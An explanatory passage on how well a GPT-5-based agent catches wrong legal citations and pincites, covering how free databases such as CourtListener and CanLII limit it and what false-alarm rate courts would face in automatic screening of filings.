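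Even for pincites, access is only part of the explanation. In the blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson reported that GPT-5 caught only 18.2 percent of wrong pages in tests for an earlier version of the study, and they blamed the lack of page numbers in free databases. In the current version, the agent reads page markers wherever CourtListener has them, and the rate is 52.8 percent. Much of the problem was apparently in the agent's design. The improvement may have lowered GPT-5's precision, which was 47.6 percent in an earlier draft, *Benchmarking Legal Hallucination Detection*, seven points higher than now.

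Canada has broader free access to case law through CanLII, a nonprofit database that covers all Canadian courts and is nearly complete for cases since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore expect a person without a lawyer to confirm a case with "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII doesn't allow automated access, so an agent like the Princeton one can't use it.

CourtListener also lacks a citator. The open one planned for it was still in preparation when Gao described the project in *Semantic Search Is Now on CourtListener*.

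Liu and colleagues also suggest that courts screen filings automatically on arrival, so that clerks spend less time hunting for cases that don't exist. With GPT-5's agent, a clerk would have to sort through about 18 false alarms in every 50-citation brief. A tool that only looks up whether each case exists would be more practical, but the clerk would still have to search elsewhere for each case marked "not found", because about one in ten real citations would get the same result.
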